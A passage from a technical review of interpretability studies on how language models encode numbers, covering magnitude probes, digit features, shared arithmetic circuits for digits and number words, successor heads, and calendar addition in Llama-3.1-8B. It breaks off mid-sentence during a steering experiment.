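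Fu and colleagues therefore also fitted linear probes to predict the remainder, and scored them on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes on a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 96 at period 2 and 85 at period 10. An LSTM (an older type of network) trained on the same text had a taller period-10 spike, but its probes scored no better than chance.

The researchers then replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies. The spikes remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. When they instead moved numbers into other passages but kept each sequence of numbers intact, the period-10 score dropped from 85 to 29. The transformer had evidently learned about last digits from the words and numbers around each number, not just from how often each number appears.

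Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance throughout. Divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 are both properties of a quantity, but of the two, the last decimal digit reveals only divisibility by 2. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition written in base 15, the probes succeeded for 3, 5 and 15 instead. These features depend on how people write numbers, so they belong with Dehaene's visual code for digits, to the extent that a text model can have one, rather than with magnitude.

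### Where size and spelling mix

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* tested the behavior of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than looking inside them. It asked them to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared these ratings with the difference between the numbers on a logarithmic scale and with their edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. By edit distance, 47 is equally close to 48 and 97.

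On average, both measures together explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings. The logarithmic measure alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%. The balance moved when the prompt marked the numbers as integers or as strings of text, using the programming labels `int()` and `str()`:

| How the prompt presented the numbers | Logarithmic difference alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|
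| No label | 61% | 21% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% |
| Marked as strings | 41% | 31% |

Spelling affected the ratings even with the integer label, and the mix of size and spelling varied between models. GPT-4o's ratings followed size and spelling almost equally (43% and 36%), while those of Llama 3.1 70B followed size far more closely than spelling (78% and 11%). But the question "how similar are these numbers?" is ambiguous, and a person might well call 100 and 200 similar because both are round. The ratings show which properties a model can use when answering, but not how it stores them.

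A similar mixture appears inside models. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured distances between the vectors for the numbers from 4 to 20 in six models. He tested whether the distances followed the logarithm smoothly or had an extra jump between 9 and 10, where numbers gain a digit. In all six models, including the jump gave a better fit at every layer chosen for the main test. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbours. There was no jump at 15, where the number of digits stays the same.

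Whether two numbers fell on opposite sides of 10 explained 5% (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) to 27% (Phi-3.5-mini) of the variation in distance beyond what the logarithm explained. A similar test found a larger effect at 100. Tokenizers account for some of this, because most of the models need an extra token for 10. But Llama 3 uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100, and it still has jumps at both boundaries.

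In a pure magnitude code, the gap between 9 and 10 would differ from the gap between 8 and 9 only by the ordinary logarithmic shrinkage. People show some such effects of the digits too. Cacioli cites a 1981 experiment by Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu in which the time people took to compare two-digit numbers changed abruptly between decades. His own study presented all numbers as digits. Running the same test on "eight", "nine", "ten" and "eleven" would help separate the effect of written length from that of size, because the spelling of the words doesn't mark the step from nine to ten.

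Models also mix magnitude with the unit used to express it. In his Weber's law study, Cacioli found that two expressions for the same duration or distance in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar vectors than different amounts in the same unit. The logarithmic line in that study is evidently specific to a particular way of writing an amount.

### Size in two notations

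If a model has a magnitude code that doesn't depend on the digits, it should place 570 and 5.7 × 10² at nearly the same point on its value line. Yuchi and colleagues tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers 2 to 9 digits long, with one number in each pair written normally and the other in scientific notation, and asked the models "Which is larger?" They fitted their logarithm probes at every layer to the vector at each number's last token.

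In Mistral-7B, the jointly fitted probe had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. Two probes transferred poorly. The one fitted on decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and the one fitted on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals.

The high figure is weaker evidence than it looks, again because the lengths vary so much. On numbers spread evenly within these lengths, a formula that used only the number of digits would score about 0.99, and one that also used the leading digit would score above 0.999. The median error is better evidence of a fine-grained value, since length and leading digit alone would leave an error of nearly 5%. In scientific notation, the last token is normally the exponent, which nearly determines the size by itself. In an ordinary decimal, the last token holds the final digits, so the model has to work out the size from earlier tokens. Probes fitted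 on one notation are therefore unlikely to transfer perfectly to the other.

The low figures don't prove that the two notations use separate directions. Ordinary R² drops when predictions are off by a constant, even if the direction is right. On these numbers, a probe that read every value about 30 times too large would score close to 0.56. The figures could also be low because, as Yuchi and colleagues suggest, one notation alone doesn't fully determine the probe's weights, much like the digits in the toy example of joint probes. One formula can clearly read both notations from Mistral's vectors, but the results don't show that the model itself uses a common value line.

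The same models had trouble answering the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one worked example and after ordinary fine-tuning (further training) on 8,000 such pairs. It also gives the accuracy of a linear probe that picks the larger number from the vector at the end of the question.

| Model | Answers, one example | Answers, after fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
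| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 84.1 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |

The probes were right more than 90% of the time, and the models 50 to 70% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that the models encode more information than their answers show. That is partly fair, but the probes had 8,000 training examples and the models had one. Given the same 8,000 examples, the models' average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, which closes most of the gap. Llama 2 and Mistral had been copying the position of the answer in the worked example, and almost always chose the second number. Extra examples in the prompt helped every model.

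The models may not have compared the numbers themselves, because a linear probe can subtract one logarithm from the other if both are available at the end of the question. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the two sizes their probes predicted, accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other and reached chance when they were within about 15%. In four of the seven models, the probe that picked the larger number directly did much better on these close pairs, so those models had probably computed something more precise than two noisy estimates of size.

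The probes also did much worse on real text. For numbers in scientific papers, the R² in Mistral-7B fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Numbers in papers serve many purposes, and the model may represent their sizes along different directions depending on the purpose.

To test whether better internal representations would lead to better answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models again, this time also rewarding them for making the larger number easy to decode. Average accuracy rose another 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. Because this changed the models' training and not their internal state while answering, it doesn't show that they use the encoded size to compare numbers. The study also doesn't test whether models represent 570 and "five hundred seventy" as the same size, because both of its notations use digits.

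### Whether models use the size

The main sign of a magnitude code in people is the distance effect, in which numbers are easier to compare when they are further apart. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B every pair of numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit. It chose the larger number 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A magnitude code would make pairs that differ in the hundreds by far the easiest, so the model seems to have compared the written digits.

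Results differ when a comparison can't be settled from the digits, with models making more errors on numbers that are close together. Yuchi and colleagues found this even in GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model that scored 94% on their task. Cacioli asked models to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct 75% of the time when the larger number was 5% bigger and 89% of the time when it was three times as big. From this he estimated that the model needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, which is within the human range.

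But the resemblance to people is weak. Under the simple formula for human comparison, a person with a spread of 0.2 in their internal values would score about 57% on the closest pairs and almost 100% on the widest. Fitting Llama's two scores would require a spread of 0.05 for the closest pairs and 0.63 for the widest. Llama did better than a person would on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones, which suggests that it worked out some expressions exactly and misread others. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

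Interventions give more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues had Mistral-7B add 5678 and 1234, then replaced the state at one digit of 5678 with the state at the same position in a run that added 9999 and 1234. At the token for 7, their probes could read the value of the number so far, which is 567 in the first run and 999 in the second. If later layers used that value, swapping the state there should have changed the sum greatly. But the model answered 6932, the sum of 5698 and 1234, as if only the 7 had become a 9. The same happened with the other digits. Mistral's tokenizer gives every digit its own token, which makes digit-by-digit addition natural, so the result might differ in Llama 3, whose tokenizer doesn't.

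The value direction did have some influence on the output when the researchers intervened at the answer. Pushing the state there along this direction, across layers 14 to 19, made the model give a larger answer than before in 73% of cases, though any larger number counted as a success. For 2936 + 3519, it printed 12515 instead of 6455.

Levy and Geva tried to change single digits exactly in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model printed exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Moving the state along a value line to reach a specific number succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases. The digit circles clearly matter for repeating a number exactly, but the many failures suggest that the model also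 represents the digits in some other form. A value line was very unlikely to pass this test, because a magnitude code doesn't contain exact digits.

Comparison is a fairer test of magnitude. Cacioli shifted Llama's internal state along a direction fitted to number size while the model compared expressions like "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts along random directions did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, the size direction had barely more effect than a random one. He concludes that the model doesn't use the later arrangement to compare numbers. But he fitted the direction on only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions fit perfectly, so he may have missed the one that affects the comparison.

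## Arithmetic in digits and in words: accuracy and shared components

Language models are usually much better at arithmetic in digits ("44 + 22") than in words ("forty-four plus twenty-two"). This gap could mean that they use different components for the two formats, but accuracy alone can't show this, because the errors may arise in reading the numbers, adding them or writing the answer. Researchers have therefore also looked inside models to find which attention heads and neurons are used in each format.

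### How much the format changes accuracy

Reddy and colleagues gave models the same 336 calculations with the numbers in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The four large models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) did about 66 to 87% worse on average than with ordinary digits. But their transcoding was largely intact, since they were right 77 to 92% of the time when asked only to rewrite a number in ordinary digits.

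A list that matched each unfamiliar numeral to an ordinary digit helped more than any other change to the prompt, while naming the script didn't help noticeably. So the models could often do the arithmetic once the prompt led them to convert the numbers. But the prompts required the answer in the same script as the question, so some failures may come from writing the answer in that script.

The Chinese version comes closest to testing number words, because it spelled out 3,826,995 in characters that mean "three hundred eighty-two ten-thousands, six thousand nine hundred ninety-five". In the study's statistical model, the odds of a correct answer in Chinese were about 1/35 of the odds with ordinary digits, the largest drop among 15 scripts. Tamil numerals lowered the odds almost as much (to 1/30), so spelling the numbers out may not be the reason. The study didn't include English number words.

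When Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits but changed the punctuation, writing 922,436.38 as 922.436,38, as people do in much of Europe, the odds of a correct answer fell to about a tenth. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60% across the unusual styles, so much of the loss came from difficulty interpreting the notation, not from an inability to calculate. *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) found a similar effect in a task that requires no calculation. The 71 models tested read numbers from Arabic text with an average accuracy of 28.8% without examples and 74.5% with three. A comparison of formats is hard to interpret unless each prompt includes at least one worked example.

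Models don't always do worse with number words than with digits. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 text embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector for use in search. The vector for a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to the vector for an answer with a 20% stake than to one with a 5% stake. The models got this right 54% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. With plain whole numbers, accuracy fell from 56% for one digit to 50% for four.

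When Deng and colleagues replaced numbers like 24 with "twenty-four", most of the models did slightly better. They suggest this is because number words are more likely than long numerals to consist of familiar tokens. But the scores were close to chance, so neither format gave the models much usable information about size. The task also required comparison rather than arithmetic, so the result doesn't conflict with the large advantage for digits in sums.

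### Sequences of digits, words and months

In 2023, researchers began to compare the components that models use for different formats. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of digits, number words and months. They placed the sequences in ordinary text, such as a list of people born in February, March and April. Then they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on random sequences. They measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct next item over the one it had just seen, such as 4 over 3 after 1, 2 and 3.

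Four heads mattered for all three kinds of sequence. The table shows the drop in performance after removing each one. In each head's label, the number before the point is the layer.

| Head | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Based on the heads' attention patterns, Lan and colleagues proposed that head 4.4 detects neighbouring items that are in order, head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, and head 9.1 focuses on the most recent item and promotes its successor. The MLP in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next item. Removing it reduced performance by more than 90% in every task, and the correct item usually became the model's top prediction only after that layer.

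These components also handle months, so they deal with order, not quantity. April comes after March but isn't larger than it, so GPT-2 could use the same heads for all three tasks without a common code for numerical size. The experiment also removed each MLP as a whole, so it couldn't test whether separate groups of neurons within layer 9 turn "three" into "four" and 3 into 4.

Lan and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2-7B. Removing the heads in any of the three sequence circuits made the model fail on 92 to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing random heads made it fail on only 20 to 33%. Arithmetic evidently depends on some of the heads that continue sequences. However, the random heads are a weak control because they weren't chosen for being important to any task. A better control would have been heads that matter for an unrelated task, such as copying a name.

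### Digits and number words in GPT-J

A direct comparison of arithmetic in the two formats appeared the same year. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?", then ran a second question with different numbers and replaced the output of one component with its output from the first. If the component carried information about the numbers or the answer, the model should now lean towards the first question's answer, $r$, and away from the second's, $r'$. They measured this as

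$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability before the swap and $P^*$ the probability after it.

In GPT-J, attention heads in the middle layers carried information about the numbers to the last token, where MLPs around layer 20 produced the answer. The last-token MLPs in the second half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all the MLPs (on a log scale) with digits and 27.8% with number words. When the paired questions had the same answer, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, these shares fell to 4.4% and 4.5%. So in both formats, these MLPs mostly carried the result, not the numbers in the question.

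The gap between 40.2% and 27.8% could come from the range of numbers used. The digits went up to 300, but the words stopped at "twenty" because GPT-J's tokenizer splits longer ones. This difference in range probably also explains why GPT-J was more accurate with words (81.3%) than with digits (67.8%).

In their closest comparison, Stolfo and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 20, written as digits and as words. They ranked the 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output at layer 19 by their effect on the answer, and took the top 400 for each task. Digits and words shared 50% of these coordinates, compared with 9.8% expected by chance. As a control, they used questions that required the model to find a number in the text, such as how many apples Paul has. The top coordinates for those questions overlapped by only 22 to 23% with those for arithmetic, so preparing to print a number doesn't explain most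 of the 50%.

The models answered word questions with words, so the overlap doesn't come from producing the same token. But a model's stored vectors for "seven" and 7 tend to be similar, so some of the same coordinates may promote both. The overlap is also measured in coordinates of the output vector, and different sets of neurons can affect the same coordinates, so the 50% may overstate how much of the computation the two formats share.

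### Thirteen models and four formats

The most detailed comparison comes from de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They made 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers of two or three digits each. Half involved a carry. Each problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words ("cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a") and Italian words ("quarantaquattro più ventidue fa"). They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from six families: Qwen 3, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Phi-4. Every prompt included one worked example in the same format.

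Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words. No model reversed this order, although some did equally well in two of the languages. The contrast with GPT-J, an older model that correctly answered 81.3% of its questions posed in words, suggests that number size matters a great deal, perhaps because words for larger numbers take more tokens. The example in each prompt suggests that the models had to answer in the language of the question, so the scores probably reflect trouble writing number words as well as reading them.

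### Attribution patching, step by step

To find out which neurons each model used in each format, de Varda and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast approximation of ordinary patching. It begins with a pair of prompts that differ only in their signs, such as $x$ = "44 + 22 =" and $x'$ = "44 − 22 =". The model answers both. Call its answers $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$, which should be 66 and 22. For any prompt $z$, the model's preference for the plus answer is

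$$m(z) = \log P(\hat{y} \mid z) - \log P(\hat{y}' \mid z)$$

The analysis used the model's own answers, whether right or wrong. Most of its answers in Italian are wrong, and using the correct answers would have picked out neurons that could lead to the right result instead of those the model relies on. The researchers left out problems where the model gave the same answer to both prompts or where the two prompts had different numbers of tokens.

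Next, they rescaled the preference to run from 0 on the minus prompt to 1 on the plus prompt, so that they could average it across problems:

$$M(z) = \frac{m(z) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

Ordinary patching would now run the model on the minus prompt, set one neuron to its value from the plus prompt, and record how far $M$ rises. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for every problem. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

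$$\text{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\, \nabla_i M$$

The first factor is the difference in neuron $i$'s activation between the two prompts. The second is the gradient, or how fast $M$ changes when that activation changes slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the plus prompt and 0.5 on the minus prompt, and the gradient is 0.02. Its score is 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03, which predicts that the swap would move the model 3% of the way from preferring 22 to preferring 66. The model processes each prompt once, and one backward pass then gives the gradients for every neuron.

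De Varda and colleagues averaged the scores over the problems in each format and called the top 1% of neurons that format's circuit. They scored only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so the analysis excludes attention heads and the positions where the model processes "forty-four".

### What an overlap of 0.145 means

The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one of them. When the circuits are the same size, the share of each one that also belongs to the other is

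$$s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

For English, $J$ averaged 0.145, so $s$ is 0.29 / 1.145, or about a quarter. The table gives the results for each language and for two randomly chosen sets.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Share of each circuit in common |
|---|---|---|
| Digits and English | 0.145 | 25% |
| Digits and Spanish | 0.078 | 14% |
| Digits and Italian | 0.069 | 13% |
| Two random sets of 1% | 0.005 | 1% |

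In Llama-3.1-8B, each circuit contains about 4,590 neurons. An overlap of 0.145 would mean that the digit and English circuits shared about 1,160 neurons, compared with 46 expected by chance.

Two sets of neurons can easily overlap more than chance predicts, though. If the important neurons for both formats lie in the same quarter of the layers, two random selections from those layers would have 4% in common. Some neurons may also score highly on almost any task because they help to produce the next token. A comparison with a non-arithmetic task, like the one done in GPT-J, would show how much of the overlap is specific to arithmetic.

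It's also unclear how high the overlap could go. Even two digit circuits built from separate halves of the digit problems would share less than 100% of their neurons, because many neurons lie close to the 1% cutoff and noise would affect which ones are included. The 25% overlap for English would look low if two such circuits shared 90% of their neurons, but fairly high if they shared only 50%. De Varda and colleagues don't report how much two digit circuits overlap.

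### Predicting which models and problems succeed

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were also more accurate in English (r = 0.75, p = 0.003). The correlation was weaker in Spanish (r = 0.58, p = 0.04) and not significant in Italian (r = 0.47, p = 0.10). These figures are rough because there were only 13 models, several from the same family. More capable models may also have both higher overlap and better accuracy in words, without one causing the other.

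The results for individual problems are more informative because they compare a model with itself. For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the neurons in the digit circuit. This total, which they call the loading, measures how much the circuit contributed to the model's preference on that problem. Loading correlated positively and significantly with correctness in 12 of 13 models in English (median correlation 0.38), 11 in Spanish (0.32) and 9 in Italian (0.29).

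The models almost always failed when the loading was low, and they succeeded more often but still made many mistakes when it was high. Using the digit circuit therefore seems close to necessary for solving a word problem, but far from sufficient.

Easy problems could produce some of this pattern if models both solve them more often and use the digit circuit more on them. In Llama-3.1-8B, loading helped predict success in all three languages, beyond what could be predicted from the model's confidence and two linear probes trained to predict correct answers. But uncertainty about the next token predicted success about as well as loading in English, and much better in Spanish (20.4% of the variation against 5.3%). None of the checks included the obvious measures of difficulty, such as the number of terms or digits in the problem.

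Because attribution patching is an approximation, the researchers also performed the actual intervention on all 13 models. While a model read the minus version of a problem, they set all the neurons in its digit circuit to their values from the plus version and measured how much of the preference for the plus answer returned. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and language, the effect was larger on problems the model had solved correctly, and the difference was significant in 32. Random neurons from the same layers predicted success much less well.

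This confirms that neurons found using digit problems influence the answers to problems written in words. But both prompts in each swap were in the same language. The researchers never inserted values from "44 + 22" into "forty-four minus twenty-two", so the check doesn't show that the neurons carry the same information in both formats.

### Separate machinery or unreliable access

The 25% overlap may mean that models use partly separate components for digits and for words. Three quarters of the English circuit lies outside the digit circuit, and the share is even higher in Spanish and Italian. This is roughly what one would expect from Campbell and Clark's interacting codes.

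Alternatively, a model may have one mechanism for arithmetic that number words often fail to activate. The English circuit is an average over problems that the models mostly got wrong. If the mechanism was inactive in many of those cases, the average would include neurons involved in guessing or other failed attempts, and the overlap would be low even if every correct answer in words came from the same neurons the models use for digits.

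McCloskey's theory fits this second account, since he would place the failures in comprehension. Dehaene's theory also fits, though less obviously, because it assigns multi-digit written calculation to the visual code. People would therefore convert a long sum in words into digits before calculating. A model that did the same would get sums in words wrong whenever it converted them incorrectly.

De Varda and colleagues lean towards a single mechanism. In a further analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, they used equal samples from each format, with 80% of the answers correct. A circuit from any format predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. Digits are evidently not special, as one would expect if all four formats shared a circuit. But word circuits predicted success on digit problems rather weakly (0.26 to 0.28), so some neurons may serve only one format.

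Circuits built only from digit problems that the model got wrong hardly predicted its success on problems written in words. The correlations were −0.05 in English, 0.11 in Spanish and 0.10 in Italian, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for circuits from correct answers. If wrong answers are such a poor guide to which neurons matter, the overlap figures for Spanish and Italian, where most answers were wrong, are probably too low. But the wrong answers came from 400 problems and the correct ones from 1,600, so some of the difference may be noise.

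A single mechanism that the model can't reliably access seems to explain the failures better, because accuracy was close to zero when the digit circuit did little. The circuits may still differ when a model succeeds. The researchers could test this by measuring the overlap again using only correct answers, or by disabling the digit circuit and checking whether the model can still solve the English problems it used to get right. If it can, it must have other neurons that do arithmetic with words.

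### The same numbers with the sign reversed

The choice of prompts imposes a more basic limit. "44 + 22" and "44 − 22" contain the same numbers, so a neuron that responds to the presence of 44, whatever the operation, has the same activation on both. Its $a_i(x) - a_i(x')$ is then zero, which makes its score zero and excludes it from the circuit even if it is essential to the sum.

High-scoring neurons respond to the operation, to the result (66 or 22), or to a combination such as 44 in an addition. Some of the overlap between digits and English may therefore come from neurons that distinguish adding from subtracting, whether the prompt uses "+" or "plus". The two formats could share these neurons even if the model represented 44 and "forty-four" in unrelated ways. They could also share a code for the numbers but use different neurons for the operation. The patching check can't distinguish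 these cases because it uses the same pairs of prompts.

Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing formats by changing the numbers and keeping the operation the same. The 50% overlap they found therefore can't come from neurons that only distinguish plus from minus. When they changed the operation instead, the effects appeared in similar layers, but they didn't check whether the same coordinates were responsible.

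Still, the late MLPs in GPT-J had little effect when the numbers changed but the answer stayed the same, so the 50% probably reflects the answer more than the numbers in the question. Both studies looked for overlap at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. Neither measured whether "forty-four" and 44 share a representation when the model first reads them.

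## Where words and digits become a common number

Some of the earliest evidence on how a model first processes "seven" and 7 comes from naming the next item in a sequence, a simpler task than arithmetic. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that promote "Tuesday" after "Monday", "four" after "three" and 4 after 3. These successor heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

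### Successor heads and the last digit

Gould and colleagues followed a short path through each model, in which a token's stored vector passes through the first layer's MLP, then through a single attention head, then directly to the final step that gives every token a score. They called a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens tested, it gave the next item a higher score than any other item in the same sequence. The sequences were the numerals up to 200, the number words up to "twenty", the ordinals from "first" to "tenth", days, months and letters. For "three", the test compared the score of "four" with the scores of other number words, such as "two" and "nine", but not with the score of the numeral 4, so it doesn't show whether these heads choose the right format.

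In the closest study, Gould and colleagues examined one head in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. To find what the head reads, they trained sparse autoencoders on the first MLP's output. For each numeral, they looked for the feature whose removal most lowered the score of the next number. Numerals with the same last digit tended to have the same top feature. On average, 58.5% of the numerals with a given last digit shared the most common top feature. They call these shared features mod-10 features.

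To test whether the features carry over to other formats, they then fitted a linear probe to predict the last digit of the numerals from 0 to 500 and applied it unchanged to 102 other tokens, including number words from "one" to "nineteen", Roman numerals, months and days. It was right for 94 of them, where guessing would get about 10. The eight errors were January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV. The probe was right for every number word, even "eleven", which contains neither a 1 nor the word "one". Levy and Geva's probes transferred less completely from digits to words, but they had to recover all of a number's digits, and the words went up to "fifty", which includes numbers made of several tokens.

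The head also uses these features. When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth". Such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29 when the new digit was larger than the old one, but mostly failed when it was smaller. The heads favour larger numbers anyway, and changing the last digit of 35 to 3 gave a result ten too high. The mod-10 features have no such bias, so the head must also read other information about the number. The edits didn't work for days or letters.

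A mod-10 feature most closely resembles, among the psychological theories, one component of McCloskey's abstract code, in which 12 and "twelve" both contain {2}10EXP0. The feature has the same value for 2 and 12, so it isn't a magnitude code. If it responds to "eleven", it isn't a code for written digits either.

### Separating the number from its format

If "seven" and 7 share features for the number, the rest of each vector might just mark the format. Gould and colleagues tested this idea by treating the first MLP's output for each token as a sum:

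$$h(i, s) = v_i + v_s$$

Here $v_i$ stands for the item's place in its sequence and $v_s$ for the sequence itself. If this decomposition holds exactly, the vectors for number words differ from those for digits by a constant vector, so both formats represent the number along the same directions.

The researchers fitted one linear map to extract a token's place and another to extract its sequence, then combined the place of one token with the sequence of another. The place of "February" and the sequence of "one" should give "two". On 500 held-out pairs, the combined vector decoded to the right token every time. The individual tokens had appeared in other pairs during training, so Roman numerals, which had not, were a stricter test. The place of VII gave 7 with the sequence of 1, "seven" with the sequence of "one", and "Sunday" with the sequence of "Monday". Only I, V and X failed, probably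 because the model read them as letters. For example, I, the ninth letter, gave "nine" when combined with the sequence of "one".

This is good evidence that Pythia gives digits and single-token number words a common representation after only one layer. The evidence doesn't cover multi-token number words such as "forty-seven", whose parts the model must first combine.

### How Llama adds six months to August

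In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues traced whole additions through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They wrote the amount to add as a word in the calendar questions, as in "six months after August", and wrote the ordinary sums in digits. A mechanism shared by all these tasks would have to handle number words, digits and month names.

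At the token "August", the model arranges the months in a circle. It was right every time when the answer fell in the same year but only 55% of the time when it didn't, which suggests that it doesn't answer by moving six places round the circle. If it did, passing December should make no difference.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, to locate the numbers inside the model. The researcher first writes a simple account of the task. Here the account has three variables: the starting month, the amount to add and the answer. It predicts what should happen if one variable changes. For example, if the starting month in "two months after April" is replaced with the one from "six months after October", the answer should be December, not June.

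A computer search then looks for a small set of directions that behave like that variable. It leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, to minimise

$$-\log P\big(y^{*} \mid o,\; R^{\top}h_o \leftarrow R^{\top}h_c\big)$$

Here $o$ is the April prompt, $c$ is the October prompt, and $y^{*}$ is the predicted answer, December. The arrow stands for the subspace swap described earlier, from $c$ into $o$. If such swaps give the predicted answer on pairs the search didn't use, the directions probably encode the starting month.

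For each task, Feucht and colleagues drew 4,096 pairs from the prompts that the model answered correctly and kept 512 for testing. They ran the search at every layer, using the vector at the last token. The table gives the percentage of test swaps in layer 18 that produced the predicted answer. The best subspaces used 8 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions for months and weekdays, and 14 to 16 for hours and sums.

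| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount to add, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Sums in digits | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The amount to add reaches the last token by about layer 15, and the starting month by layer 18. The MLP in layer 18 combines them. Immediately after this MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, because the model has begun to use the answer instead. The circle of months doesn't appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

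The two numbers in a digit sum are harder to swap separately, even before the MLP. The model may have partly combined them by then, so the calendar tasks and ordinary addition match more closely for the answers than for the inputs.

### Moving sums between digits and calendars

To test whether the answers have the same form, Feucht and colleagues swapped them between tasks. When they moved the answer to a month question into a digit sum, the model usually printed the month question's total, sometimes with 100 added. Totals of 3 and 15 both give "March", but the model printed different numbers for them. So at layer 18 the model still represents the total and has not yet converted it to a month.

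This experiment also explains some of the model's mistakes. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. But when the researchers moved its internal answer into a digit sum, it gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of such cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to turn the total into a month.

In the opposite direction, moving the answer of "6 + 8 =" into a month question should produce "February". These swaps succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

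The weekday results are less convincing. They fit the prediction only if Monday counts as 5, a numbering the researchers adopted after seeing the data. In the steering experiment, a different numbering worked best, with Saturday as 0. *A Geometric Calculator*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, whose researchers took part in the study, describes Llama as converting August to 8, adding 6 and converting 14 back to February. That description is fair for months, which have a standard numbering, but Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers weekdays.

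### Steering with digit features, and the 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next asked which features carry the total. They fitted probes for Fourier features with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, using only sums in digits, and then used the probes to change the model's answers to calendar questions. To steer the model towards a total of $n'$, they replaced its position on each circle of period $T$ with

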